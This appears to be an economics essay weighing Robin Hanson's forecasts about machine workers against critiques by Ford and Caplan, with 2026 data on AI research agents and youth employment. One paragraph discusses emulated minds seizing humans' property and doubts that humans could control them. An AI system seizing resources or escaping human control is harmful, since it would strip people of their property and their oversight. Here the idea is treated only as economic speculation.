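In his *Response to Robin Hanson*, Ford worried about total production, not how people divide it. He imagined a publicised breakthrough, unemployment passing 15% and then 20%, and homeowners who stop paying their mortgages because they expect to lose their jobs. He cited Hanson's example of machines taking half of all job types within four years. Hanson conceded that a sudden, unexpected change would be disruptive, but denied that production had to fall. Ford pointed to the recession then under way, in which production had fallen.

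Hanson is right about the long run. Whatever the economy produces is somebody's income, and the owners can spend it on more machines as well as on luxuries. But we can't use his model to answer Ford's question about the first few years, because it assumes that everyone who wants work finds it at the going wage and that every saved dollar becomes new capital, which rules out a slump. Ford proposed taxing the gains and paying most people an income. That would help with or without a slump, since even Hanson's growing economy contains people who own nothing.

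### Rich retirees

The economist Bryan Caplan restated Hanson's forecast more plainly in Bet On It's *What the Future Holds*, after a 2011 conversation in which the two nearly agreed. Hanson had written that most of our descendants would live near subsistence, and Caplan pointed out that these "descendants" are robots. Biological humans would live far above subsistence because they would own land, capital and vast numbers of machines. Caplan summarized this as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", after Julian Simon, who expected people to keep getting richer, and Thomas Malthus, who expected population growth to hold wages down.

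By 2016 he was less friendly. Reviewing *The Age of Em* on Econlib, he objected that Hanson calls humans marginal although they would be "fabulously wealthy and ultimately in charge", like shareholders in a company. Hanson cast doubt on that control in a reply to a reader in the comments, writing that controlling ems isn't always easy and asking how much control shareholders really have over public firms.

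Caplan was more worried about theft. Hanson hopes that ems would leave human property alone because they would depend on the same laws and have social ties to people, much as workers today do not rob the retired. But ems would run so fast that thousands of years would pass for them in one human year. Caplan calculated that if each generation had a 0.5% chance of seizing everything, the risk would be about 40% a year. The 0.5% is invented, and the calculation treats each generation's choice as independent, but a stable legal system might protect owners for a very long time. Caplan also thought that employers would copy only docile people. Still, any arrangement would last for less human time in a faster machine society, and Hanson expects the new growth mode to give way to something else after only a year or so. Hanson's hope about social ties is also weaker for machines that are not copies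 of anyone's friends or relatives.

Caplan criticized monthly doubling most harshly. In the book, Hanson notes that a 3D printer can make half of its own parts in about three days. If the other half took ten times as long, the printer could still copy itself in five weeks. Caplan replied that the real world has hundreds of bottlenecks, including zoning, natural resources and any crucial task that ems do badly. He said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the growth rate. His objection is strong against the monthly figure, since a printer that copies itself still needs plastic, power and space. It is weaker against the 18-month figure in the 1998 paper, which already assumes diminishing returns.

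Management could be another bottleneck in Hanson's model. Falkenstein argues that extreme intelligence is of limited use in running large organisations, though he did not apply this view to Hanson. The model's L counts ordinary workers, with no bonus for genius, so his point would matter mainly if a machine workforce that doubles every ten months needed directing from the top. If only people could do that directing, and they earned 5% of output, as exclusively human jobs do in Hanson's example, growth would slow to a doubling every 27 months. Falkenstein would presumably leave the coordinating to markets.

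### Machine workers in 2026

Some machines now do parts of a highly paid job unaided. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, reports that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, points out that the results were uneven. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks involving monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those involving writing inference code, which runs finished models for users.

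Hanson's version with many job types predicts uneven progress. The costs suggest that these agents are still largely complements to human researchers. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest users up to $23,000. The company spends this on top of salaries, which makes sense if the agents make its researchers more productive.

Evidence from the wider job market is mixed. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used payroll records from the firm ADP and found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed jobs. The losses were concentrated where AI automates work instead of assisting with it. The gap, as measured in an August 2026 update to the study, widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, mainly because firms hired fewer young people, according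 to *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”* (冷眸, 2026), an article on the Chinese site Huxiu. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and the researchers found no widespread displacement.

AI may not be the whole cause. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, and part of it began before generative AI was in wide use. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used a national household survey and found no jump in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026, even after counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. Both results can be true if young people shut out of jobs exposed to AI are finding other work.

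None of this resembles the collapse in Hanson's model, where people keep working for falling pay. In the 2025 payroll study, the adjustment came mainly through fewer jobs rather than lower pay. Employers may be slow to cut wages, or AI may so far be replacing only the simpler tasks that firms used to give beginners.

In a 2011 discussion with Ford, quoted by Econlib (2011), Hanson said that machines were slowly taking over human jobs and would continue to do so, with no sudden surge in sight. Kling commented that the bottom of a long S-shaped curve can look like a straight line for some time. The job figures for 2026 are consistent with either steady displacement or the early part of such a curve.
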